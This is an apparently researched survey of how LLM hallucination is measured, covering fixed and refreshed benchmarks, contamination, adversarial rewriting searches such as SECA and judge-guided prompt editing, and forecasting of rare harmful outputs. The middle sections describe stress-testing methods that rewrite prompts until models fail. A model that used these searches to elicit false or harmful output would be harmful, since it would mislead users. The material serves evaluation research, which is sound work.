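Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write, filter and revise the 6,000 original questions of AA-Omniscience. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and require short, exact answers. For example, one question is which Arkansas county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 court case. The difficulty check used models from many laboratories, so no single model's failures determined the set. The researchers acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could still bias the results for OpenAI's models.

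When Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the easy questions in October 2026, it also removed questions it had made public, added new ones, and revised ambiguous or faulty ones. In its description of its methods, Artificial Analysis says the current version has 3,000 questions and each model answers every question once.

Models take the test without tools, and the prompt in the original paper tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Users seldom include such an instruction, and without it the same questions might produce more hallucinations.

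Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on this test. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If Astra answered about two thirds of the test correctly, much like other leading models, then it gave wrong answers to about 20% of all questions. Argon's wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

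Another leading model's scores show that high accuracy and a high hallucination rate can go together. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest on its page, and a net score of 46. The difference means that Fable 5.1 answered 22% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly 69% of the 32% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score despite answering fewer questions correctly, because it guesses much less.

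This rate leaves out correct answers, so it is less sensitive to the removal of easy questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 25%. If the tester removes 30 questions that the model gets right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its wrong answers rise from 10% to 14% of all questions, but its hallucination rate stays at 25%.

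The hallucination rate still depends on which difficult questions remain. A tester could choose questions that models tend to guess at, such as ones about obscure court cases with familiar-sounding names, or questions so strange that most models would abstain. The first set would give a much higher rate than the second, even if models answered no more questions correctly in the second.

### Asking easy questions repeatedly

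In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test that takes nearly the opposite approach. Its 544 prompts are tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues run the prompts repeatedly and measure how often a model gets a family right every time.

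The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They could solve every family when given four tries, but were consistently right on only 80.5% to 92.4% of them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the model with 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest-scoring model was consistently right on 18.6%.

For the best models, much of this gap follows from arithmetic. If a model's errors are independent and it is right 97% of the time, it will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The stricter measure matters most to someone who relies on a model for many small steps. With a 2% error rate per step, a 50-step task has a 64% chance of containing at least one error.

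A low score partly reflects failures other than hallucination. A wrong count of mugs is a false statement presented as fact, but 52 of the prompts test whether a model obeys restrictions such as formatting rules, and breaking a formatting rule isn't a hallucination. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so people who send only text would be less exposed to these failures.

Kelly and colleagues also selected for easy questions that models sometimes get wrong. They developed their categories from failures shared on social media, and required that a failure on each original question would seem absurd. They tried each original question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. If the attempts are independent, a question that every model gets wrong 3% of the time has a 46% chance of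 being kept, while one that every model gets wrong 0.1% of the time has only a 2% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the questions that models almost never get wrong, so the leading models' error rate of 2% to 4% per attempt is probably higher than their rate on equally simple questions not selected for failure.

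## Automated searches for the worst case

An automated search also writes new versions of questions, whereas filtering can only keep or discard existing ones. The search uses the tested model's answers to decide what to try next. Researchers call the results worst cases, but that term can refer to very different numbers for the same model.

### What "worst case" can mean

The worst case can mean the highest hallucination rate on any single prompt in a fixed set. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour, and *worst-query risk* as the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. A model might hallucinate in 1% of its responses to the whole set but in 60% of its responses to one prompt.

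It can also mean the rate after a search has rewritten the prompts within a stated *budget*, the maximum number of rewrites or rounds.

Or it can mean the chance of at least one failure in n tries. If every try fails with probability p, and the tries are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1% chance of hallucinating on each try, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1% in 10 tries, 9.5% in 100, 63% in 1,000 and over 99.99% in 10,000. Any model that sometimes hallucinates will almost certainly do so if someone tries often enough.

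The formula multiplies the chances of avoiding failure on each of n tries, which is valid only if the result of one try doesn't affect the chance of failure on the next. Suppose a model always fails on one question in 100 and never on the others. Asking it 100 questions drawn at random gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, as the formula predicts. But drawing one question at random and asking it 100 times gives only a 1% chance, because every try has the same result.

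The average number of failures is simpler to calculate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability, so a rate of 0.1% means an average of 1,000 failures per million responses. The paper also lists independence as an assumption for this calculation, but the average is correct without it as long as the failure rate is right. Independence affects how far the actual count is likely to be from the average.

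### Rewriting questions while keeping their meaning

In a typical search, one language model proposes rewrites of a prompt, the target model responds to them, and the search scores each rewrite by how close it came to producing a failure. The next round starts from the highest-scoring rewrites.

*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic subjects. It included only questions for which every target model gave the right answer the highest probability, which is the opposite of filtering for failures. In each round, a small model proposes three rewrites of each of the three best versions so far. SECA keeps those that make a particular wrong answer more likely and that a larger model judges to have the same meaning as the original. With a limit of 30 rounds, it tries at most 270 rewrites per question, which takes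 about two minutes.

Liang and colleagues count a hallucination when the target picks a wrong option and then gives a false or unfaithful explanation. The table shows the percentage of questions that produced at least one hallucination in 1, 10 or 30 tries, averaged over 16 subjects.

| Model | Question | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | Original | 4 | 26 | 47 |
| Llama-3-3B | Rewritten | 23 | 65 | 81 |
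| GPT-4o-mini | Original | under 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rewritten | 18 | 25 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Original | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rewritten | 25 | 31 | 35 |

GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on about one original question in 1,000 when it had a single try, and on nearly one rewritten question in five. The successful rewrites tended to be longer than the originals and to use more varied vocabulary. They worked better on subjects that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall, such as law and philosophy.

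These results also show that the formula overestimates the failure rate over repeated tries when questions differ in difficulty. If Llama-3-3B had a 4.4% chance of failing on every original question, the formula would give 36% for 10 tries and 74% for 30. The actual figures were 26% and 47%. For GPT-4.1-nano on rewritten questions, the formula would give 94% for 10 tries, three times the actual rate. The search seems to have found wordings that made the model fail almost every time on some questions, but to have had little effect on others.

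### Editing prompts with a judge's feedback

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a less restricted search in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*. They started with 500 prompts that ask about a supplied text, taken from seven datasets and covering ten topics. A language model judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for one kind of error, either adding information that the text doesn't support or misreading the text and reasoning wrongly from it. An editor model then revised the prompt using the response, the score and the judge's explanation. The search ran for up to five rounds for open models and ten for closed ones, and it kept the edited prompt whose response scored highest.

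In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was both target and editor, and Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported additions and from 29 to 79 for misreadings. After editing, the judge classified 77% and 74% of the responses, respectively, as strong hallucinations. The first rewrite added about 25 points on average and later rewrites together added another 29, so a search limited to one round would have raised the score by only about half as much.

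A score of 82 doesn't mean that 82% of responses contained a hallucination. Lee and colleagues also checked individual claims in the 1,000 responses that the search kept. The supplied texts did not support 1,352 of 3,821 claims (35%), and 577 responses (58%) contained at least one such claim. Lee and colleagues give no matching figures for the original prompts, so the increase in these percentages is unknown. Unsupported claims can be true, so the percentages cover more than false statements.

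The rules of the search affected the result considerably. In the main experiment, the target saw the judge's criticism of its previous response and an instruction to hallucinate less from the second round onward. Searches succeeded 71% of the time for additions and 66% for misreadings, where success mostly meant moving the response into a more severe category. Without this warning, the success rates were 98% and 96%. With the warning and Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, they were 46% and 39%.

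Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts developed against Mistral-7B to four other models. On each of the five models, between 107 and 114 prompts scored at least 80, so the models looked about equally vulnerable. But their scores on individual prompts were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.19), and only 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five. A developer who relied on prompts from a search against another company's model would probably miss many of its own model's worst failures.

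Both papers tested mainly small or older models. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapted SECA to questions about supplied documents and tested somewhat newer models. Rewording caused GPT-5-mini to give unfaithful answers to 25% of the questions it had first answered faithfully about financial documents, 24% of those in a general set and 70% of those about documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge. For GPT-5-chat, the figures were 16%, 10% and 57%.

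The 70% and 57% are not rates of false statements. When a document is deliberately wrong, a model that states the truth from memory counts as unfaithful. Of the failures that the adapted SECA found in commercial models, 23% involved refusing, hedging or claiming to lack information, which are closer to abstention than to hallucination. Faulty reasoning was involved in 29%, and unsupported or invented content in only 11%.

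### Whether a rewrite is still the same question

When a search rewrites a question, the right answer should stay the same. Otherwise, marking the model against the old answer produces a false failure. The rewrite should also be something a person might write. Searches that replace individual words or word fragments often break both rules. When Liang and colleagues ran one called GCG, 96% to 98% of its prompts no longer meant the same as the originals, and most were gibberish.

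The SECA paper reports almost no such errors, but the same model that approved the rewrites during the search also measured the errors. Two people checked a sample of its judgements. Of the pairs the model had accepted as equivalent, one rejected 23% and the other 32%. If a third of SECA's successes against GPT-4o-mini were invalid, the single-try rate on rewritten questions would still be about 12%, far above the rate on the originals. The correction could be larger, because a rewrite that changes the answer is especially likely to count as a success.

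To check whether SECA's rewritten prompts read naturally, Liang and colleagues measured how predictable they were to GPT-2, an early language model. The rewrites were about as predictable as the originals. This rules out gibberish, but it doesn't rule out fluent sentences that nobody would use to ask the question.

Lee and colleagues' editor made larger changes. It most often cut material from the supplied text or removed instructions to avoid unsupported claims. Instructions to stick to the text, or to abstain when it was insufficient, appeared in 86% of the original prompts and 64% of the edited ones. Many real users leave out such instructions, so the edited prompts may still be realistic, but the task is no longer the same.

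An expert reviewed 50 of the edited prompts. The supplied text was enough to answer 43 of them, but only 35 also asked for nothing beyond it, so 30% failed the review. A request for missing details resembles a false-premise question, and a good model would say that they are missing. Lee and colleagues also used a model to help apply stricter checks, including one for logical consistency. Of the 219 prompts that passed, 89 (41%) still produced unsupported claims, compared with 58% of all edited prompts. Invalid edits therefore seem to explain part of the effect but not most of it.

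### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

A developer might test 1,000 prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a method for estimating how bad the worst of those later prompts will be. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, and extrapolates from the highest values instead of searching for failures.

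They first convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Their method assumes that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and converting it back to a probability gives exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

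Suppose one test prompt in 100 causes a hallucination in at least 0.1% of responses, and one in 1,000 does so in at least 1%. Between these points, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line stays straight, −log p falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 would then cause a hallucination in at least 4.6% of responses, and one in 100,000 in at least 13%.

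To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a specific piece of harmful information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 others, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

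Much of that error concerned very small probabilities. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 full responses per prompt and checked each for useful harmful information, which is closer to how a tester would measure hallucination. Forecasts of the worst prompt's elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

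None of these experiments measured hallucination. Testers could use the method for that, but they would have to grade many responses to every prompt. The method would also be unnecessary for ordinary hallucination rates of a few percent, which a sample of 1,000 prompts can estimate directly. It would be more useful for rare and serious hallucinations, such as an invented dose of a dangerous drug.

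The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the test data, and on test prompts and later prompts coming from the same distribution. The test set must also include the kinds of prompt that will prove worst. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100.

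They tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all 11 models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had been too low only 34% of the time, perhaps because one model had generated all the prompts for a given substance from the same instructions. Real prompts are more varied, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind of prompt.

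### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A search can contribute to an estimate of how often failures happen if the tester knows how much it favoured the prompts it chose. In *importance sampling*, a tester draws prompts from a distribution q that makes failures more common than they are under the distribution of interest, D. Each failure then counts for D(x)/q(x), the ratio of the prompt's probabilities under the two distributions:

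failure probability = average over q of [D(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)]

Suppose one in 10,000 real prompts is risky, half of the tester's prompts are risky, and the model fails only on risky prompts. Each failure in the test then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the model fails on 30% of the risky prompts, it fails on 15% of the test, and its estimated failure rate on real prompts is 0.15 × 0.0002, or 3 in 100,000.

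Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the chance that a random prompt would make a model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They ran each of three very small models about 4.3 billion times to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would probably not produce even one example.

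Importance sampling gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to a model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary prompts and extends it to rare outcomes. It did better than ordinary sampling, and it can be used without first finding a failure. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that a method of this kind tends to overestimate the rarest events.

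Wu and Hilton point out that any search method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the ratio D(x)/q(x). They could calculate it because they defined D themselves, by drawing each part of a prompt independently. For SECA or Lee and colleagues' editor, D(x) would be the probability that a user writes the exact prompt x, which nobody knows.

More recent methods avoid this problem by estimating something narrower. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful response to one fixed prompt by sampling from a less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model and devotes more of the computation to partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure. Similar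 methods could reduce the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities for rare hallucinations, but the tester would still have to choose the prompts.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead define an artificial distribution of prompts using another model's vocabulary. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often such prompts produce extremely long responses in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They caution that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

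### What a successful search establishes

One valid, repeatable failure refutes a claim that a model never hallucinates on a certain kind of question. If the tester reports the search budget, the result also roughly indicates how much effort it takes to find more failures. For 28% of questions, SECA needed at most 270 rewrites to find a wording that made GPT-4o-mini hallucinate at least once in 30 tries. A developer could run the same search on a new version of the model to see whether failures had become harder to find. The search would have to start afresh, because reusing the old model's failures would introduce selection bias.

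A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than a random sample with no failures. If 270 prompts drawn at random produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.1%. The same result from 270 rewrites chosen by a search sets no such limit, because the search may have missed the prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues make the same point about searches that optimise prompts, and add that these searches can also find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

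To convert a search's success rate into the hallucination rate for typical users, a tester needs to know how often people use the wordings the search found. Suppose a model hallucinates on 0.1% of questions in their usual wording and on 18% in the wording that a search found. If one user in 1,000 uses the second wording, the overall rate is about 0.12%. If one in ten does, the rate is about 1.9%.

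Few people have a reason to search for false answers deliberately, as some do for harmful instructions. But some may do it by accident, when they dislike a correct answer and keep rewording the question until the model agrees with them. They could be much more likely to get a false answer than people who ask once.

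## Question sets that are regenerated or refreshed

Most hallucination tests use a fixed set of questions that anyone can download, so a developer who collects training text from the web may pick up a test's questions and answers, often without meaning to. This *contamination* lowers the measured hallucination rate because the model can recall the test's answers, but it doesn't make the model more truthful about anything else.

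Suppose a model gives false answers to 40% of a test's questions. Half of the questions then end up in the training data of its successor, which gives false answers to 4% of those and 40% of the rest. Its measured hallucination rate is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 40% = 22%, but people who ask similar questions that aren't in the test still get false answers 40% of the time.

Fixed tests also go out of date. According to TruthfulQA's answer key, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Bang and colleagues point out that this was wrong for a while, because Thailand decriminalised cannabis after the test came out. A model that had memorised the key would have scored well by repeating the outdated claim.

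Testers can reduce both problems by regularly replacing questions or generating new ones for each run. But the new questions can differ in kind from the old ones, and that difference changes the measured rate.

### Detecting contamination

If a model does much better on questions published before its training than on equally difficult later ones, it may have been trained on the older questions, a problem called contamination. However, it is hard to make sure that the two sets are equally difficult.

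Testers can also alter the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two coding agents on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. The success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This suggests that the models were too specialised in the original tasks, but it doesn't prove that they had trained on them. Some modifications may also have made the tasks harder.

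Rewording can also hide test questions that have leaked into training data. Developers often try to remove these questions by searching for matching text, but this misses paraphrases and translations. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model with only 13 billion parameters matched GPT-4's scores after training on reworded test questions.

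A *canary string* is a long random code that test makers put in their files. Developers can search their training data for the code and leave out any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. Neither use works if someone has copied the questions without the code.

The most direct evidence that test questions have leaked comes from letting a model keep writing after it answers one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this with four base models, giving each a few solved examples and a test question. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, and copied the misspelling "examble" in one of them. This method counts only complete matches, so it can prove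 a leak but can't rule one out.

### How much contamination changes a score

ERNIE also reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, along with their answers. It answered 98.6% of the whole test correctly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also calculates a deliberately harsh score that counts every leaked question as wrong, and ERNIE scored 14.2% on that measure.

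The 84-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the leak, because the model would have got many of those questions right anyway. The same figures imply that it correctly answered about 99% of the leaked questions and 97% of the others. Either the test was so easy that the leak hardly mattered, or the other questions had leaked too and the model didn't reproduce them. The factual test TriviaQA showed little sign of a leak, since none of the four models reproduced more than 0.3% of it.

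Researchers can measure the effect better by contaminating a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one version of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six tests, five in mathematics and one in science. Average accuracy on the six tests was 42.5% for the clean version and 53.3% for the contaminated one. The averages imply that accuracy on the science test, GPQA Diamond, rose from about 42% to 59%, so the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly fell from about 58% to 41%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached only about 51%.

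Accidental leaks may have much smaller effects. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added different numbers of copies of a mathematics test to models' pretraining text, and scores improved most sharply at around 100 copies. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) removed the contaminated questions from three spoken tests of factual knowledge and compared the change in accuracy with the change from removing the same number of questions at random. One model's accuracy fell significantly on one test, but overall the contamination made little difference.

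Testers can also try to correct a contaminated score. In simulations with WinoGrande, a test of common sense, *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reduced the typical error from 4.6 to 1.5 points when many randomly chosen questions had leaked. When the leaked questions were mostly hard ones, the best correction still left an error of 7.9 points, down from 14.0.

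### Questions from the news

A model can't have memorised a question about something that happened after its training, so RealTimeQA (Kasai and colleagues, 2023) periodically collected multiple-choice quizzes from newspapers. The questions came ready-made, but the project still depended on people to maintain it. Wu, Pan and colleagues noted in *AntiLeakBench* (2024) that it had barely been updated recently.

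FreshQA, by Vu and colleagues, contains questions about facts that change quickly, and its makers update it weekly. A question about who holds a particular job can stay the same while the answer changes, so memorising an answer doesn't help for long.

Newer tests use language models to write the questions. *OKBench* (2025) gives a model a news article and asks for five very difficult multiple-choice questions that only someone with access to the article could answer. Questions about a current situation must include the article's date so that the answer stays correct. Because the process is automatic, a tester can produce a new set at any time.

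*LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests how well models search the web. Its question writer must combine information from more than one article when several are available. The question writer must also avoid anything a model could infer from knowledge before March 2025 or that a single Google search would easily reveal.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) relies more on human checking. It draws on about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped by topic. On average, ten news outlets had covered each selected story. A language model wrote 8,400 candidate questions, and people checked them all and kept 1,713. Some of the rejected questions were trivial, such as those about regularly scheduled events. The test is meant to find where a model's training data end by looking for a drop in accuracy on questions about later events.

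### Questions regenerated from Wikipedia

HalluLens, which also contains the tests with invented names, generates new factual questions each time someone runs it. The process starts with 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages. Bang and colleagues sorted these into ten groups by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links, as a stand-in for how often its content appears in training data. They draw 500 pages from each group and pick a random section of each page.

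Llama-3.1-70B then writes a question about the section and, in a separate step, answers it from the same text. If the text doesn't contain the answer, the model writes another question. The process also discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words. Human annotators checked 250 of the answers and found 97.2% correct.

The new questions are about existing facts. A developer could raise a model's score by training it more thoroughly on Wikipedia, but that would also make the model more truthful about the subjects covered there. Memorising an earlier set of 5,000 questions would raise the score much less.

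Bang and colleagues ran the whole process three times to see whether the results depended on the question set. The share of attempted questions that models answered wrongly varied between sets with an average standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. Given how many questions each model attempted, drawing different questions at random would produce a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so regenerating the questions added hardly any variation beyond sampling error. But all three sets had the same source and the same question writer, so this doesn't show that results would stay stable if either changed.

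HalluLens can also produce an almost unlimited supply of invented species and medicines, which matters because published examples can leak into training data too. A model trained on the HalluLens paper could learn that there is no Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and decline to describe it without getting any better at recognising other invented names.

### Facts that changed after training

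Wu and colleagues wanted the facts to be new as well as the questions. Their program searches Wikidata, which records when many facts started and stopped being true, for facts that changed after a model's training data ended, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It leaves out cases where the new value is the same as the old one, such as a player returning to a former club.

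The program then finds a version of a Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the article's summary mentions both Messi and the new club. A template turns the fact into a question. Testers can rebuild the set from the latest Wikidata whenever a new model comes out, without human labour. People checked a sample of the simplest questions and found that 96.7% of the answers were correct.

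The model receives the article along with the question, so it has to read new information rather than recall it. In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer. As the questions moved to more recent changes, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%. Its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%, which accounts for the entire decline. The model stayed the same, so the score fell because the questions changed.

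Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the scores on older facts, but their experiment is better evidence that a model's outdated memory can override a document it has been told to use. Their program had only just written the questions, so the models can't have trained on them. The models could have learned the facts, but knowing where Messi plays is ordinary knowledge rather than contamination.

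### Errors planted in true text

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, which tests whether models can detect hallucinations rather than how often they produce them. Three language models from different developers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, in answers from existing question sets and in records of AI agents at work. Some errors are obvious, but others are as small as changing a record's catalogue number from 20-1637 to 20-1638. The three models then scored every altered text, and Qiu and colleagues kept only those that all three rated highly.

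People checked 100 examples from each part of the set. They judged at least 95% of the examples valid, but only 84% of the individual changes in the Chinese agent records.

Because the process is automatic, a tester could plant different errors for every run. Qiu and colleagues mention this as a protection against leaks, but their published scores come from a fixed sample, which could leak like any other test.

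On altered texts about real subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 84% of the time, with half credit for answering "uncertain". Most other models scored between 50% and 70%, and guessing would give 50%. Qiu and colleagues also tested the same models on naturally occurring hallucinations. Accuracy on planted errors correlated with accuracy on natural ones at 0.95 for English text and 0.87 for Chinese text, but only 0.17 for English agent records. Planted errors therefore seem a good substitute for natural ones in text. The evidence for agents is mixed, because some other measures had correlations of around 0.7 or higher.

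### Private test sets

Another way to prevent leaks is to keep the questions secret. *FictionalQA* (2025) mentions tests that developers can take only by submitting to a private evaluation server. The questions can come from any source, and they need replacing only when they leak or their answers go out of date.

Keeping test questions secret is harder when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send them there. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted tests can enter training data indirectly, for example when developers combine datasets or train one model on another's output.

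Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answers or judging whether the questions are representative. Testers can publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest private. If earlier models did equally well on both sets but a later model does much better on the published sample, the sample has probably leaked into the later model's training data.

### How refreshing changes the mix of questions

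A set built from the news contains only questions about recent events, whereas people also ask chatbots about history, cooking and grammar. Without web search, a model can only guess or abstain on the news questions, so its hallucination rate measures how often it guesses. With search, the rate depends on whether the model searches, what it finds and how well it reads the results.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) studied when models choose to search. Half of its 400 questions concern a specific fact in a news article from November 17 or 18, 2025, and the other half are general questions on the same themes. A model with good judgement would search for the first half and answer much of the second from memory. Combining the two halves into one hallucination rate would hide this difference.

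Recent events also resemble long-tail topics because few texts describe them at first. Wu and colleagues found that some models began to do worse on changes that happened shortly before their training data ended, probably because articles about an event keep appearing long after it happens.

Researchers disagree about whether an outdated answer is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model, trained on data up to September 2023, that says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. They don't count this as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data, and they consider FreshQA and RealTimeQA unsuitable for measuring hallucination. But someone who asked after the 2024 Paris Olympics would get a false statement presented as fact. A test that excluded such errors would underestimate how often users receive false answers.

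HalluLens has a different bias. It takes the same number of questions from each of its ten groups of pages, so obscure subjects come up far more often than they do in most people's questions. But it leaves out any subject without a good Wikipedia page.

Questions written by a language model also reflect that model's habits. In HalluLens, how often models accepted an invented business, event or product depended on which model invented the name. But when Bang and colleagues replaced one of their three name-inventing models, the tested models they compared kept the same ranking.

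The generator's style can even reveal which answers are false. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell true from false answers using only surface features of the text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.973 on the question-answering part of HaluEval and 0.821 on MedHallu, in which a language model wrote the false answers. A detector could therefore do well on these tests without checking any facts. Another test, HaluBench, has the same problem because it includes 10,000 examples copied from HaluEval.

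Qiu and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 examples from HaluCheck, and both got better at detecting planted errors in new examples. But the models did worse than before on other researchers' tests of English text and agent records. They had probably learned to recognise the kinds of error in HaluCheck rather than to check facts in general. Generating more examples in the same way wouldn't fix this.

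### Comparing scores over time

When both the model and the questions change, the difference between two scores doesn't show which of them caused it. In December 2024, Vectara's leaderboard gave GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 1.5% for summaries of news articles. The company has since introduced a new version of the leaderboard, so a later model with a higher rate on the new version may not be worse than GPT-4o.

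Testers can check whether a refreshed set is harder by running the old model on the new questions. Suppose model A had a hallucination rate of 20% on last year's set and has 28% on this year's, while its successor B has 22% on this year's. The new questions are harder, and B's rate is 6 points lower than A's on the same questions. Comparing B's 22% with A's 20% from last year would make B look slightly worse.

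Replacing the questions works well for long-established facts, but less well for news. A model trained up to 2024 will do worse with every new set of events, so its successor will look better simply because its training data are more recent. Testers can compare the two more fairly by giving both the same search tool, or by asking each about events that happened the same number of months after its training data end.

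Developers also withdraw old models, so testers cannot rerun them. Testers can prepare for this with *anchor items*, questions that stay the same from one version of a test to the next. LiveBench, a general test of abilities such as mathematics and coding, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking results. Two models tested a month apart share about five sixths of their questions, and testers can compare them on those alone, but models tested six months apart share almost none.

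Anchor items have had more time to leak than new ones. If a new model beats an old one on the anchors but not on fresh questions of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. Keeping the anchors private reduces this risk.

Scores also need error bars that include the variation between sets. If scores vary between sets with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in HalluLens, the difference between scores on two separate sets has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points, so a change of less than about 3 points could easily be chance. Small sets are much less precise. If a tester writes 200 new questions each month and a model gets about 40% of them wrong, its measured rate could differ by up to 10 points between two months even if neither the model nor the difficulty of the questions changed.

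## Audits by journalists, fact-checkers and outside analysts

News organisations, fact-checkers and start-ups also test AI systems, usually the products that the public uses. Products such as ChatGPT and Google Search add web search and hidden instructions and choose which model answers, so these audits come closer to ordinary use than most laboratory tests do. But the auditors can't see what people ask, so they have to borrow questions, collect them or make them up.

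### SimpleQA questions and Google's AI Overviews

Google's *AI Overviews* are summaries, written by its Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary search results. In April 2026 The New York Times published an analysis of their accuracy, which it had commissioned from the AI start-up Oumi. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with the questions from SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

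These questions, which OpenAI had filtered for ones that its models got wrong, were never meant to represent people searching Google.

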